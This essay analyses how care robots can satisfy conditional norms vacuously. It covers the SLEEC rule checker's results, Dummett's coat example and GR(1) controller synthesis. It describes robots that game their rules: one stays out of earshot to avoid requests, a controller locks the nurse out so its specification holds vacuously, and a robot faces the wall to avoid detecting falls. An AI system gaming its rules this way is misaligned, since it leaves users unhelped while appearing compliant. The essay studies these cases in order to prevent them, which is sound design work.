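The effect on safety checks is worse. Suppose the designers use the program to check whether the three rules about falls prevent the robot from leaving a fallen user alone. The check passes, but only because no run that satisfies the rules contains a fall.

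### What the checker found

Feng and colleagues tried their program on nine case studies with 233 rules in total. The systems included care robots, a robot that directs hospital patients, a drone that detects tree diseases and software that monitors drivers' attention. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others wrote the rules. They were coauthors of the paper but did not work on the program.

The program found no vacuous conflicts, but it found 20 *situational* conflicts, where triggering a rule leads to an unavoidable violation in some circumstances but not all. Eight were in the driver-monitoring rules. Each conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three of the 20 to 33 things the system could measure. People would have trouble finding such rare combinations by reading the rules.

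Feng and colleagues think there were no vacuous conflicts because the people who wrote the rules had carefully reviewed them first. This is plausible, since a rule that always leads to a violation is easier to notice than one that does so only in unusual circumstances. But the rule writers said they would have preferred to skip the review and use the program directly, which would have saved them at least ten hours. A team that skips the review can't assume its rules are free of vacuous conflicts and should run the check, especially since the whole analysis took less than a minute for each case study.

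The result also covers only conflicts that the program can detect, and the program treats event names as unrelated unless somebody specifies a connection. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* gives the example of two rules for a low battery, one to mute notifications and the other to send the user a warning. A muted robot can't deliver a warning, so neither rule can be triggered without a conflict, but the program can't detect this unless it is told that muting blocks warnings. GPT-4 suggested the missing connection, and the paper recommends that people review such suggestions before adding them to the analysis.

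The check finds only triggers that the rules exclude. It does not show whether a trigger can occur in the robot's actual surroundings. In a flat without a smoke alarm, a rule about the alarm still passes, because the program covers runs in which the alarm sounds. To find out that it never will, a designer also needs vacuity detection on a model of the flat.

*LEGOS-SLEEC*, the 2025 paper on the program, keeps vacuous conflict as one of five checks and improves the explanations for two of the others. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each used the old version on some problems and the new version on others. All four were faster with the new version. But the new version also added automatic text completion, and nobody solved the same problem with both versions, so we can't tell from the trial how much the explanations helped. The trial did not cover vacuous conflicts.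 The paper reports 233 rules but only 40 faults, compared with 62 faults in 2024, and doesn't explain the difference.

### The missing coat

An agent can also comply with a norm by preventing its condition from being met. Michael Dummett's essay *Truth* (1959) discusses a child whose mother says, "If you go out, wear your coat." The child can't find the coat and stays in so as not to disobey. The example raises the question of whether the child has obeyed the order.

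Dummett contrasts ordering a child to wear a coat if the child goes out with a conditional bet like de Finetti's, where the bettor does better by winning than by having the bet called off. He sees no comparable difference for an order whose condition the child controls. The relevant distinction is between disobeying and not disobeying, and the child disobeys only by going out without the coat. The order is therefore an order to make the material conditional true, which the child can do by staying in.

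This seems right for the coat, since the mother doesn't want the child to be cold, and a child who stays in is warm. Both a child who stays in because of the order and one who stays in to read and never thinks about the order comply vacuously, but we might still want to distinguish them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* describes a case where the same reasoning goes badly wrong. A doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing." The nurse kills the patient. If the order was to make the material conditional true, the nurse has carried it out by making the antecedent false.

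A robot rewarded only for avoiding violations may avoid situations in which its rules apply. Suppose a robot plans several steps ahead and tries to minimise the total weight of the norms it violates. If opening the curtains takes effort and ignoring a request to open them is penalised, its best plan may be to stay where it can't hear the user, which no robot designer would accept as compliance. This problem can arise whichever conditional the designers use, because it comes from how they count violations.

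### Controllers that defeat their own assumptions

A version of this problem occurs in *reactive synthesis*, where a program automatically constructs a controller from a specification of the form A → G. A states what the designers assume about the controller's environment, and G states what the controller must guarantee. The environment is everything the controller doesn't control, including people.

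*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) points out that the controller can often influence whether A is true. If it makes A false, A → G is vacuously true, and the synthesis program accepts the controller as correct. Suppose A says that a nurse refills the robot's medicine tray again and again, and G says that the robot delivers medicine again and again. If the robot can lock the medicine room, it can keep the nurse out. The tray then stays empty and A is false, so the robot meets its specification without delivering any medicine.

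The paper covers GR(1), a widely used class of specifications in which each assumption or guarantee is either that something never happens or that something happens again and again. It gives a method for finding controllers that meet the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, but never prevent the environment from fulfilling those assumptions. The method would not produce a controller that makes the robot lock the nurse out for good.

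However, the robot could still delay the nurse. "Again and again" has no deadline, so a robot that unlocks the medicine room only once a month still leaves the nurse able to fulfil the assumption. To rule this out, the designers should assume a more definite schedule, such as a refill every day. The robot then has to give the nurse a chance to refill the tray each day.

The designers can also choose assumptions that are harder to make false. Brenguier (2016), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, looks for the weakest assumptions under which a correct controller exists, because unnecessarily strong assumptions make controllers less general and less robust. Weaker assumptions also leave fewer situations in which the guarantee lapses. If the robot has to deliver medicine only when the nurse fills the tray, the user is awake and the corridor is empty, then the failure of any one of these conditions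 excuses it. If the robot can deliver the medicine to a sleeping user's bedside table and wait for people to pass, the designers should drop the last two assumptions.

Brenguier also considers two kinds of assumption. The first covers only what the environment can ensure by itself, so the controller can't make it false as long as the environment does its part. The second is only about the controller's inputs. For the care robot, "the nurse refills the tray" is about an input. But limiting the assumption to inputs protects the nurse only if the nurse can always refill the tray, whatever the robot does. If the robot can lock the door, the designers have to include the door in the model.

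These methods could do harm if designers applied them to the wrong conditions. Suppose a designer specifies the fallen-user rule by making "the user falls" the assumption and "the robot calls for help" the guarantee. A controller that must never prevent the assumption from coming true would have to leave the user free to fall, so it might refuse to move a loose rug or offer an arm on the stairs. The designer should instead put the whole rule, "whenever the user falls, the robot calls for help", in the guarantee. The assumptions should contain only things that the robot should not prevent, such as refills and requests.

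### Tests that trigger the rule, and duties to watch

A designer who wants evidence that a robot will obey a rule has to trigger the rule. The facts that Feng and colleagues use to detect vacuous conflicts can also help produce test scenarios. If the program finds a run in which the trigger occurs and the robot obeys every rule, designers can use that run as a test. For r5, the program produces a run in which a dressed user asks for open curtains and the robot soon opens them. The designers can stage the request and check whether the actual robot does the same.

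Model checkers can provide similar examples. The engineer asks the checker to prove that no run contains both a fall and a call for help in response. If the claim is false, the checker returns a counterexample, a run where the user falls and the robot calls. Ankireddy and colleagues include this method among the standard results on vacuity, where such a run is called an "interesting witness". This run shows that the design can obey the rule, but the engineer still needs the ordinary proof that it always does.

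A test suite should also trigger each exception. For the curtain rule, the tests should include requests from a dressed user, an undressed user who is calm, and an undressed user who is highly distressed. If a rule's condition is dangerous to stage, as with a fall, the designers can use a simulation or an actor. They should then report how often each rule was triggered and how often the robot violated it.

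A robot tested before delivery can still miss conditions later. Many SLEEC rules are triggered when the robot *detects* an event. The rule from Calinescu and colleagues, for example, is triggered when the robot detects a human on the floor. If the robot spends the day facing the kitchen wall, the user can lie in the hall for hours without triggering the rule.

The designers can add a duty to watch. Its condition should arise regularly and be one the robot can't avoid, such as the time of day. For example, the robot ought to check on the user every half hour. If it doesn't, it violates this norm even on a day when nobody falls, so its owners can discover the fault before an emergency.

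The most obvious SLEEC rule for this duty, "when the robot checks on the user, it checks on the user within 30 minutes", can never be violated. Under the definition that Feng and colleagues give, a response counts if it occurs at the same moment as the trigger or at any time until the deadline, so each check fulfils the obligation it creates. The program's redundancy check would therefore report the rule. A better version uses two events, requiring the robot to *start* another check within 30 minutes of *finishing* one. It still needs a rule to start the first check when the shift begins, since otherwise a robot that never checks would comply.

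A robot that looks into the bathroom every half hour will detect more falls, but many users would rather accept some risk than have it there. The designers could let the user choose, or use a sensor that detects a fall without recording pictures. In either case, somebody should decide how much the robot has to watch, because otherwise which of its duties ever arise will depend on its route through the house.

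### When a robot may avoid a condition

We can't simply forbid robots to prevent the conditions that trigger their norms. If a robot clears a loose rug and so prevents a fall, its duty to call for help never arises, and this is better for everyone than a fall followed by a prompt call. Whether avoiding a condition is acceptable depends on the norm's purpose and how the robot avoids the condition.

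| Norm | How the robot avoids the condition | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| If you enter the bedroom, knock first | It stays out | yes, unless the user needs it inside |
| If you miss the pill delivery, alert the nurse | It delivers the pill on time | yes, it ought to |
| If the user falls, call for help | It clears the rug | yes |
| If the user falls, call for help | It keeps the user from standing up | no |
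| If you detect a fall, call for help | It looks at the wall | no |
| If the user asks, open the curtains | It stays out of earshot | no |

Like the norm about the coat, the norm about knocking restricts how the robot may act, and a robot that doesn't enter leaves the user's privacy intact. Designers can make this clear by writing the norm as a prohibition, such as "Do not enter the bedroom without knocking." The duty to alert the nurse is a contrary-to-duty norm, so avoiding its condition means obeying the norm about the pill.

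In both rows about preventing a fall, the robot avoids something bad for the user. The user loses nothing when the robot clears the rug, but loses a great deal when it doesn't let them stand. The fallen-user rule doesn't forbid the robot to confine the user, so the designers need a separate norm for that. A robot that only minimises violations of the fallen-user rule would have no reason to clear the rug rather than confine the user.

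A robot that looks at the wall prevents only the detection of a fall. A useful test is therefore whether the harm or need behind the norm has gone away, or only the signal that triggers the rule. This difference is easy to overlook in Calinescu and colleagues' rule because it mentions only the signal. Designers could write "if the user has fallen" in the norm itself and make watching for falls a separate duty. If the robot then misses a fall, the log can record a violation once somebody discovers the fall.

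Requests are different again, because the user has a right to make them. A robot that stays out of earshot takes away the user's means of getting the curtains opened. But preventing a request isn't always wrong. A robot that leaves a glass of water by the bed also prevents the user from asking for one during the night, but it does so by providing the water in advance.
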